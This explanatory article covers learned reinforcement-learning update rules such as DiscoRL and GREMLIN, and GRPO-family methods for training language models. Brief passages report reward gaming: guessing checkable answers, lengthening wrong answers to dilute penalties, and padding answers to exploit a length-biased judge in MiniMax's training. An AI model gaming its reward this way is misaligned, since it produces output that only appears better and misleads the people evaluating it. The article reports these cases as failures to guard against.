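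### Learning how to learn

Meta-learning an update rule takes two loops. In the inner loop, agents act in their environments, and the rule uses their experience to update their weights, as Q-learning or PPO would. The outer loop measures how well the agents perform and adjusts the rule. When the search ends, the rule stays fixed, and anyone can use it to train a new agent from scratch.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient, an early example of a learning rule discovered automatically. Earlier searches had mostly adjusted parts of known algorithms, but this search covered the whole update rule, including what the agent should predict, so the rule didn't have to use value functions.

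### How DiscoRL works

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) uses a neural network called the meta-network as its learning rule. This network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. If the agent chooses an action 30% of the time and the target is 40%, the update makes that action more likely.

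The agent also outputs 600 numbers, which are predictions with no predefined meaning. A DQN output represents future reward because the Bellman equation sets its target. In this case the meta-network sets the targets, so the predictions come to represent whatever helped agents learn during discovery. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. By the end of discovery, the predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the policy would soon be.

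People still designed part of DiscoRL's learning rule. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes an action-value estimate inside DiscoRL that learns from two-hot targets, much as DreamerV3's critic does.

To improve the meta-network, the outer loop works out how a change in the rule would have changed the agent, and how that would have changed the agent's reward. Let $\theta$ be the agent's weights, $\eta$ the meta-network's weights, $L_\eta$ the loss that the meta-network defines, and $J$ the reward the agent collects after the update. For a single update with learning rate $\alpha$,

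$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta), \qquad \frac{dJ(\theta')}{d\eta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}$$

Suppose raising one meta-network weight by 0.01 would have increased an agent weight by an extra 0.02, and each unit increase in that agent weight adds 5 to the agent's reward. This change to the learning rule would then have added 0.1 to the reward. DiscoRL combines such estimates from a large population of agents, each in its own environment.

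Every update also affects all the later ones, so the full calculation would have to run through an agent's whole lifetime. Over long chains the gradients can explode or vanish. Researchers usually cut the chain short, which biases the search, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

### Disco57 and Disco103

Oh and colleagues first ran the search on 57 Atari games, which produced a rule called Disco57. New agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean score of 13.86 (human = 1), ahead of earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). This interquartile mean isn't comparable with the median scores for DreamerV3 and MuZero. The agents started from scratch, but the rule had been developed on the same 57 games, so the score doesn't show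 how well the rule transfers.

The tests on ProcGen's video games and DMLab's 3D tasks do show this, because the search that produced Disco57 did not include them. Oh and colleagues then added those two benchmarks to the search, bringing it to 103 environments, and called the new rule Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms across these benchmarks. It also worked for agents with far more weights than the agents used in the search. But none of the six benchmarks involves controlling a robot with continuous forces.

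The search takes a lot of computation. Finding Disco57 took about 34 billion steps of play, and finding Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's AI processor cores for 60 hours, or about 14 years on a single core. Other people don't have to repeat the search, because Oh and colleagues released Disco103's weights for anyone to use.

### Small games with one difficulty at a time

Luo ran the learning rule Disco103 on small games that each isolate one difficulty. In Catch, where a paddle has to catch a falling ball, Disco103 learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. Much of this tolerance comes from a memory that the rule carries from one update to the next. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, Disco103 learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

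The search doesn't seem to have found a better way to explore. Disco103, DQN and A2C (an older relative of PPO) all solved DeepSea, a problem much like the combination lock, in most runs at a depth of 12 steps, but none did so reliably at greater depths. Someone also still has to choose Disco103's learning rate. In a larger version of Catch, it came close to its final score after about 133,000 steps with a rate of 0.01. With a rate of 0.0003, it needed about 500,000 steps but eventually scored slightly higher.

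Disco103's ranking also changed between tasks. In a version of Catch that never restarts, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, but on a tracking task DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 0.73. In another test, Luo reversed the controls partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but when Luo gave both agents the same size of replay memory, DQN did slightly better. Disco103's apparent adaptability therefore came from how much old experience each agent kept rather than from the discovered rule.

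### Partners that learn

Disco103 was discovered in single-agent environments, which don't change in response to an agent's learning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, November 2026) tested the rule with partners that were learning at the same time. Luo and Li carried out more than 1,800 training and evaluation runs, mostly with pairs of agents, and compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams.

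In three simple multi-agent games, Disco103 had a lower average score over training than MAPPO in all 24 pairs of runs. On a navigation task, Disco103 was far behind after 131,000 steps but slightly ahead after a million, with an average return of 1.83 against 1.74. Even then, both agents reached their goals in only 68% of Disco103's episodes, compared with 95% of MAPPO's.

In Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with, while Disco103 scored only 2.8 with its own. Disco103 did better than MAPPO with ten unfamiliar partners, but only because training did it less harm. Both averaged about 13 with those partners before training, and afterwards Disco103 averaged 10.0 and MAPPO 3.0. Two of the partners were scripted cooks that could make soup without much help. They earned about 64 with an untrained agent, 47 with a trained Disco103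 agent and 11 with a trained MAPPO agent, which kept getting in the way.

Luo and Li suggest that Disco103 struggles partly because it can't take account of how its own updates will change its partner's learning. Ordinary policy-gradient methods such as MAPPO don't do this either, so this limitation can't fully explain the difference. The two systems also have different networks and use stored experience differently, so it's hard to tell how much the rule itself matters.

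### Random games as training material

If a discovered rule depends on the games people choose for the search, an obvious remedy is to generate the games at random. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried this on a small scale, also in November 2026. In each game, a neural network with random weights takes a state of 32 numbers and one of four actions, and outputs the next state. Two more random networks determine the reward:

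$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2} f(s_{t+1})$$

The agent loses half a point whenever it departs from a randomly generated strategy, $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$, and gains or loses up to half a point depending on the state it reaches. Every episode lasts 128 steps. Gaspard kept only games in which a version of DQN could beat simple patterns of actions, and chose 16 of them for the search.

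The search followed DiscoRL's method for 225 million steps, less than 1% of the number Disco57 used. Gaspard then trained new agents for 4 million steps each on the 16 games, on four similar games held back from the search, and on six designed by people. The table shows average scores on the six human-designed games, with five agents per method.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
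|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule it started from on all 26 games, so training on random games can improve a learning rule. But it lost to DQN on all six human-designed games and on all 16 games used in the search. Its results were also erratic. In Space Invaders, three of its agents nearly matched DQN, while the other two did worse than the untrained rule. Gaspard ran the search only once, so another run might turn out quite differently.

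The last four tasks in the table are Atari games used in the search that discovered Disco103, yet it lost to DQN on two of them and barely improved on the untrained rule in Breakout. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they had far less training than the agents in DiscoRL's published tests. Disco103 was still improving quickly on Qbert at the end, so longer training might have changed the ranking. Still, a rule's success on a game doesn't guarantee success on the same game with a different input, network and amount of data.

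### Language models as algorithm designers

A language model can propose a learning rule as readable code, which researchers then test by training agents. Goldie and colleagues compared this with several other methods, including training a neural network to act as the rule and then copying that network's behaviour into another network or a formula. They used each method to redesign parts of RL training, such as the optimizer or the term in PPO that discourages large policy changes.

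The language model's proposals for the PPO term did worst on the environments used in the search but best on new ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to how closely the proposals resembled PPO, which already works on many tasks. The language model did badly at designing a simple optimizer with many unfamiliar inputs, and only neural-network rules used those inputs well. The language model also needed a good existing algorithm to start from, and its optimizers needed a learning rate tuned for each environment. Goldie and colleagues ran each search once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

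In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had language models write complete update rules. To get less familiar rules, they banned actor-critic methods and bootstrapping. An evolutionary search kept the better rules, combined them and prompted the models for changes. Testing one rule took 25 training runs, and ten rounds of the search took about 300 hours on four GPUs.

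One of the two best rules learns a model of the environment, plans a few steps ahead and trains the policy to copy the plans. On ten standard tasks, it beat the best of PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC on two, tied on two and lost on six. Its biggest win was on Swimmer, where it scored 248 to PPO's 95. But Tessler had found that Swimmer needs a longer horizon than the usual discount factor gives, so the other algorithms might have scored much higher with better tuning. On Walker2d, a walking robot task, the rule scored 1,604 to SAC's 4,595. These scores are from the best point in each run, after separate tuning for each task, and performance often fell again before training ended. Sygkounas and colleagues say the rules recombine existing mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new kind of update.

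DiscoBench tests AI agents on designing algorithms in 14 areas of machine learning, several of them in RL. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents develop an algorithm on some datasets or environments and tested it on others the agents hadn't seen. None of the three language models they tried matched the standard algorithms overall, and the best produced working code in about two-thirds of its attempts. The standard algorithms' advantage grew on the unseen problems, which suggests the agents had tailored their algorithms to the examples they were given. The ranking of the new algorithms also changed between datasets within the same task. All three language models were open models from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist, so these results are weak evidence of what the best current models can design.

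Automatic discovery can also produce specialized algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that evolves programs, to find better algorithms for games with hidden information. This took less human effort than designing them by hand.

### Does discovery remove specialization?

So far, discovered rules have still been specialized, mostly through the choice of training environments. Oh and colleagues found that their rules improved as they added more environments, and more varied and complex ones. The search does not select rules for their performance on problems it leaves out. GREMLIN, for example, was trained on short games with constant rewards, which rarely required the long build-up of momentum that Acrobot does. People also decide what information the rule receives and what it can change, which limits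 what any search can find.

This could still be an advance. Adding a robot simulator to a collection of training environments may be easier than inventing an algorithm that handles both robots and Atari, and everyone who uses the resulting rule would benefit. DiscoBench offers some support for this. Goldie and colleagues used another language model to improve an agent's instructions, and instructions developed on 30 different tasks led to better algorithms than instructions developed on one task 30 times.

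But a few extra environments may not be enough. Luo and Li briefly continued Disco103's search on multi-agent tasks, producing 24 modified rules. Matching the search conditions to the later training conditions gave no clear benefit. They also ran a longer search that produced 48 rules, but left large-scale tests for later. Disco103's original search used 103 games and 3D tasks, none of which involved a walking robot or a partner that was also learning.

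## Has reinforcement learning on language models settled on one method?

Researchers who train language models with RL have settled on a family of closely related methods, mostly variants of an algorithm called GRPO, but not on one version. The choice between versions may matter less than you would expect from the number of papers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) changed one part of a stable training recipe at a time. The changes mainly affected how fast the model learned, and it ended up about equally good each time.

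### What pretraining changes

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe this as an MDP. The state is the question plus the answer so far, each action adds one token, and nothing about the next state is random or hidden. Maths problems, programming and essay writing all take this form, so the same network and type of action can work for all three.

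An agent with random weights couldn't learn this way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible 1,000-token answers, nearly all of them gibberish. A pretrained model has already learned from text which continuations make sense, so it often solves a problem within a few attempts. Zichen Liu and colleagues point out that RL can't improve a model that never produces a correct answer, because the model never receives a reward. They gave six pretrained models eight attempts at each of 500 maths problems, and every model succeeded often enough to be ready for RL.

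Software can also check many answers. Khatri and colleagues used an algebra program to compare final answers in maths, and ran tests on code. *DAPO*, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, describes rewriting maths problems to make checking easier. If the answer was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$, a whole number. Researchers call such automatic scores verifiable rewards. A model can still score well without sound reasoning, for example by guessing the answer to a true-or-false question.

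### Was the algorithm ever the main problem?

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in his 2025 essay *The Second Half* that RL had mostly been missing prior knowledge. He divided RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before training. Researchers had concentrated on the algorithm and started nearly every experiment from scratch. In 2019, Yao had combined a language model with RL to play text adventure games, but the agent needed millions of steps to improve at one game and couldn't transfer what it learned to another.

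Yao thinks the agent failed to generalize because it could only act, whereas a person facing a new game can first think that a dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest might hold a weapon. Letting an agent write out such thoughts adds an unlimited number of useless actions. He compares this to adding endless empty boxes to a game in which one of two boxes contains a million dollars. A pretrained model can handle this because it has learned which thoughts tend to be useful. He writes that the algorithm "might be the most trivial part" once an agent has good priors and can reason.

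There is good evidence that priors matter this much. Zichen Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, with RL for 27 hours on eight GPUs. Its score on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. An agent without pretraining would have scored zero. They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for the reasoning model R1-Zero, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and checked its own work before any RL. Further pretraining on maths raised the score a small Llama model could reach with RL. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which RL greatly improved Qwen models but barely improved Llama ones.

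The range of tasks also supports Yao. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes using one RL algorithm on about 50,000 maths problems, 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming problems, several thousand software repairs and 25,000 more general requests. Before language models, a researcher might have used a different algorithm for each kind of task.

But the details of the algorithm still matter. In the DAPO paper, Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024 when trained with plain GRPO and 50% when trained with the paper's own variant. Pretraining made it possible for one algorithm to work on many tasks, but a poor version of that algorithm still lost much of the benefit.

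### From PPO to GRPO

PPO estimates advantages with a value network. For a language model, that network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It also has to predict a reward at every token, although the reward normally arrives only after the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to avoid this. The model answers the same question $G$ times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

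$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, and PPO's clipping limits the change.

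If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A larger group helps on hard questions. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one correct answer in a group of eight, but a 47% chance in a group of 64, the size that DeepSeek used.

GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point. That is easy with a maths question, but a robot would have to return to the same position each time. Some researchers have gone back to value networks for language models. Khatri and colleagues describe VAPO, a version of PPO that pretrains its value network and outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on long reasoning problems.

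### Length and difficulty

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that most variants of GRPO change one or two terms to fix a particular defect. One defect affects answer length, because GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over the group. With an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. Among correct answers, the short ones get a stronger push per token.

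R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout its training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Zichen Liu and colleagues argue that the bias from GRPO's division by answer length may have caused part of the growth. They found the same division in several popular PPO implementations, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes the division. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally.

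Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. It doubles the advantages when four of eight answers are correct (a standard deviation of 0.5) and roughly triples them when seven are correct (about 0.33).

### Groups that give no signal

As a model improves, more groups contain only correct answers. If it answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all eight answers will be correct in 43% of groups. *DAPO* (2025) deals with this by throwing out groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and sampling more questions until the batch is full.

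Groups can also lose variety because the model becomes too certain. With PPO's usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Rare tokens that might start a new line of reasoning therefore become more likely only slowly. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

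Its remaining changes concern answers that run past the maximum length. Plain GRPO marks these answers wrong even if their reasoning was sound. The team first tried leaving them out of the update, then later added a penalty that rises linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 point at 20,480.

The AIME score rose from 30% to 36% when the team left out the overlong answers, to 38% with the higher clipping limit, to 41% with the gradual penalty, to 42% with equal weight for every token, and to 50% with the replacement of uninformative groups. The team added each change on top of the earlier ones, so the last one might have contributed less than eight points on its own.

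### Unstable probability ratios

The probability ratio in PPO and GRPO is meant to correct for the fact that an older version of the model wrote the answer. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this correction works only when averaged over many samples. GRPO has just one sampled token at each position, so the ratios mostly add noise, which accumulates over long answers.

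Their variant, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer $y$ to the question $x$:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If an answer has three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 1.08 and its cube root is about 1.03. All three tokens then get the same weight. Averaging over thousands of tokens keeps $s$ very close to 1, so Zheng and colleagues set the clipping limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it.

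Researchers designed GSPO partly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of the network's many components, called experts. After one update to a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, about 10% of the experts handling the same answer had changed. This made the token ratios fluctuate, and GRPO couldn't train the model properly unless the researchers recorded which experts had been active and reused them. GSPO trained it without this workaround and learned faster.

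The MiniMax team found a different problem with clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often start a useful change of direction, but they were rare in the model's answers. A rare token's probability can easily double in one update, which makes its ratio 2. This is well above the limit, so PPO's clipping removes the token from the remaining updates on that batch. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, so these words lost most of their influence on training.

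MiniMax's variant, CISPO, limits the weight on each token but keeps the token in the update:

$$\min(\rho_t, \rho_{\max})\;\hat{A}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token}_t)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability ratio. With a limit of 4, a token whose ratio is 2 still contributes fully. On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half the training steps.

### Stale data and rounding errors

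Writing answers takes much more computing power than learning from them. In a typical experiment by Khatri and colleagues, 64 GPUs wrote answers and 16 updated the model. To avoid leaving either group idle, large systems run both at once, so the model learns from answers written by slightly older versions of itself. A common arrangement is to write one large batch and then make eight updates from it, so the later updates use increasingly old data. PipelineRL instead sends the new weights to the writing GPUs after each update, and those GPUs use the new weights even to continue half-finished answers. This keeps the data fresher and reduces the time GPUs spend waiting.

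The program that generates text and the program that trains the model also round numbers differently, so they can give different probabilities for the same token with the same weights. This distorts the ratios before any learning happens. In MiniMax's model, the problem stopped the reward from rising. MiniMax fixed it by calculating the final layer with 32-bit precision, which raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99.

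Ordinary optimizer settings could also cause trouble. Most of the gradients in MiniMax's training were smaller than $10^{-14}$, far below the usual $10^{-8}$ for Adam's $\epsilon$, so the team lowered $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$. Atari agents have needed similar adjustments.

### Why did papers recommend opposite things?

By the middle of 2025, different papers recommended normalizing advantages within each group, across the whole batch, or not at all. Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the main options in one program. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. At each size, they used a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an aligned model, which Alibaba had trained further to follow instructions. Each training set had 5,000 maths problems that were all easy, all medium or all hard. They took eight answers per problem and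 measured accuracy on six maths tests.

Many of the techniques helped only in some conditions:

| Technique | Helped | Didn't help much, or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| No division by the standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Aligned models | Base models |
| Equal weight for every token | Base models | Aligned models |
| Leaving out overlong answers | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens |

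The best value for a setting could also depend on model size. Among aligned models, the smaller one did best with an upper clipping limit of 0.32, the highest value tested, and the larger one did best with 0.28.

For base models, the researchers recommend two techniques. The first is to subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and the second is to give every token equal weight. With only these techniques, a version of PPO without a value network beat both GRPO and the more complicated DAPO. On the smaller model, the performance of GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed.

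This explains how two careful papers could reach opposite conclusions. But the study tested only one family of models, and only on maths. Its published configuration also lists a single seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The main tests of DAPO, GSPO and CISPO also used Qwen models. Zichen Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models answer maths questions unusually well before RL, and suspect that their pretraining included question-and-answer text. The best algorithm for Qwen might therefore not be the best for a model with different pretraining.

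### A higher ceiling or a faster climb?

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know which techniques would still matter with far more computation. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on maths with a model of 8 billion weights. They tested each version on 1,000 problems held back from training, and fitted its success rate $R$ after $C$ GPU-hours to a curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

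$R_0$ is the starting level and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The model makes half its total gain by $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. Two methods may therefore approach the same ceiling at different speeds, or the method that leads early may have the lower ceiling.

The experiments started with a version of GRPO and changed one thing at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Using 32-bit precision in the final layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The GSPO and CISPO losses both had much higher ceilings than DAPO's. Three ways of normalizing advantages performed about equally well.

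The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which includes CISPO, PipelineRL and the precision fix. To see which parts were necessary, they changed one part at a time back to its earlier version and trained each combination for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were now within 0.02 of each other, about as much as three identical runs had differed. Replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss left the ceiling about the same but slowed learning, lowering $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. With the same midpoint, a model trained for four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ would have made 94% of its total gain with CISPO and 92% with DAPO's loss.

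So the precision fix and the loss made a large difference to the original recipe but little to the final one, most likely because they protect against some of the same failures. Rounding errors distort probability ratios, and DAPO's loss is very sensitive to those ratios, so fixing either the errors or the loss may be enough. The original recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which makes its estimated ceiling less reliable.

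Khatri and colleagues still recommend keeping all the parts, because one that seems unnecessary may matter elsewhere. The precision fix helped again when they trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. CISPO was also easier to tune than DAPO. Limits of 4, 5 and 8 on its weights gave nearly the same results, while changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed its performance ceiling.

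GSPO worked less well for them than for Zheng and colleagues. The original clipping limits didn't work well on their 8-billion-weight model, and several runs suddenly failed partway through. Restarting from an earlier point fixed the problem for the smaller model but not for Scout. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, and stability on such models was supposed to be one of GSPO's main advantages. They looked for a bug but found none. The two teams used different models and software, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

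Larger changes to the training run changed the performance ceiling more than most changes to the algorithm did. The table shows the fitted values for ScaleRL.

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion weights | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

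Longer answers and larger batches both slowed early progress, so a short test would have favoured the wrong settings. Scout passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL computation, which further supports Yao's view that the starting model matters most.

ScaleRL's performance was also predictable. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely matched the second half. A team can therefore compare methods using shorter runs, as long as those runs are stable and long enough to show where the curve is heading.

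### Long agent tasks

These comparisons mostly involved a model writing one answer to one maths problem. An agent that repairs software or searches the web may take dozens of actions, each returning new information. GRPO normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if an agent makes 49 good decisions and then one that makes the task fail, training makes all 50 less likely.

*DeepSeekMath* describes one remedy, scoring each step of a solution and giving each token credit for the scores that follow it. Zheng and colleagues offer a version of GSPO for multi-turn tasks that allows different advantages within one answer. Both need a person or another model to judge the intermediate steps. GRPO can also collapse when researchers use it to train search agents, as *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) discusses.

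Researchers haven't moved to an entirely different algorithm for agents, at least in published work. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses GRPO with PPO's clipping and a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the development from older policy-gradient methods through PPO and GRPO to methods for agents, presenting each as a fix for a failure of the one before. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* still advised readers to choose between variants by symptom. For example, it recommends Dr. GRPO if answers keep getting longer but not more accurate.

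### Tasks without checkable answers

No program can check whether a story is good, so for creative writing and similar tasks MiniMax used another language model as the judge. The judge compared each new answer with a reference answer and gave it a score of −1, 0 or 1. It tended to score longer answers higher even when they weren't better, so the model being trained could get more reward by padding its answers. Varied training data and deliberately misleading examples often failed to prevent this. The team had to watch for answers that got longer without getting better, and recalibrate the judge during training.

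Using a learned judge also affects the choice of algorithm. Its scores are reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, so researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to its starting point. Zichen Liu's team and the DAPO team left out this penalty because a program that checks the final answer doesn't have that weakness, and a reasoning model may need to change a lot during training.

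In a 2026 talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect said that for many real tasks, people work out what the agent should have done only after seeing what it did. He argued that training an agent on such feedback requires building suitable tasks and scoring methods as well as choosing an algorithm. His company has a commercial interest in this work, but MiniMax's trouble with its judge supports his point.

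### Do gains carry over between subjects?

Khatri and colleagues trained one model on maths and code together, and it improved predictably in each. Its ceiling on maths was 0.595, compared with 0.610 for training on maths alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The algorithm therefore worked on both subjects, but because the model practised both, the experiment doesn't show whether practising maths alone would make a model better at code.

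*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) proposes starting with RL on maths to develop reasoning skills for other subjects, and uses DAPO for that stage. *DeepSeekMath* provides some evidence of transfer, though only within maths. RL on questions from two English maths collections improved the model on every other test the team tried, including Chinese ones.
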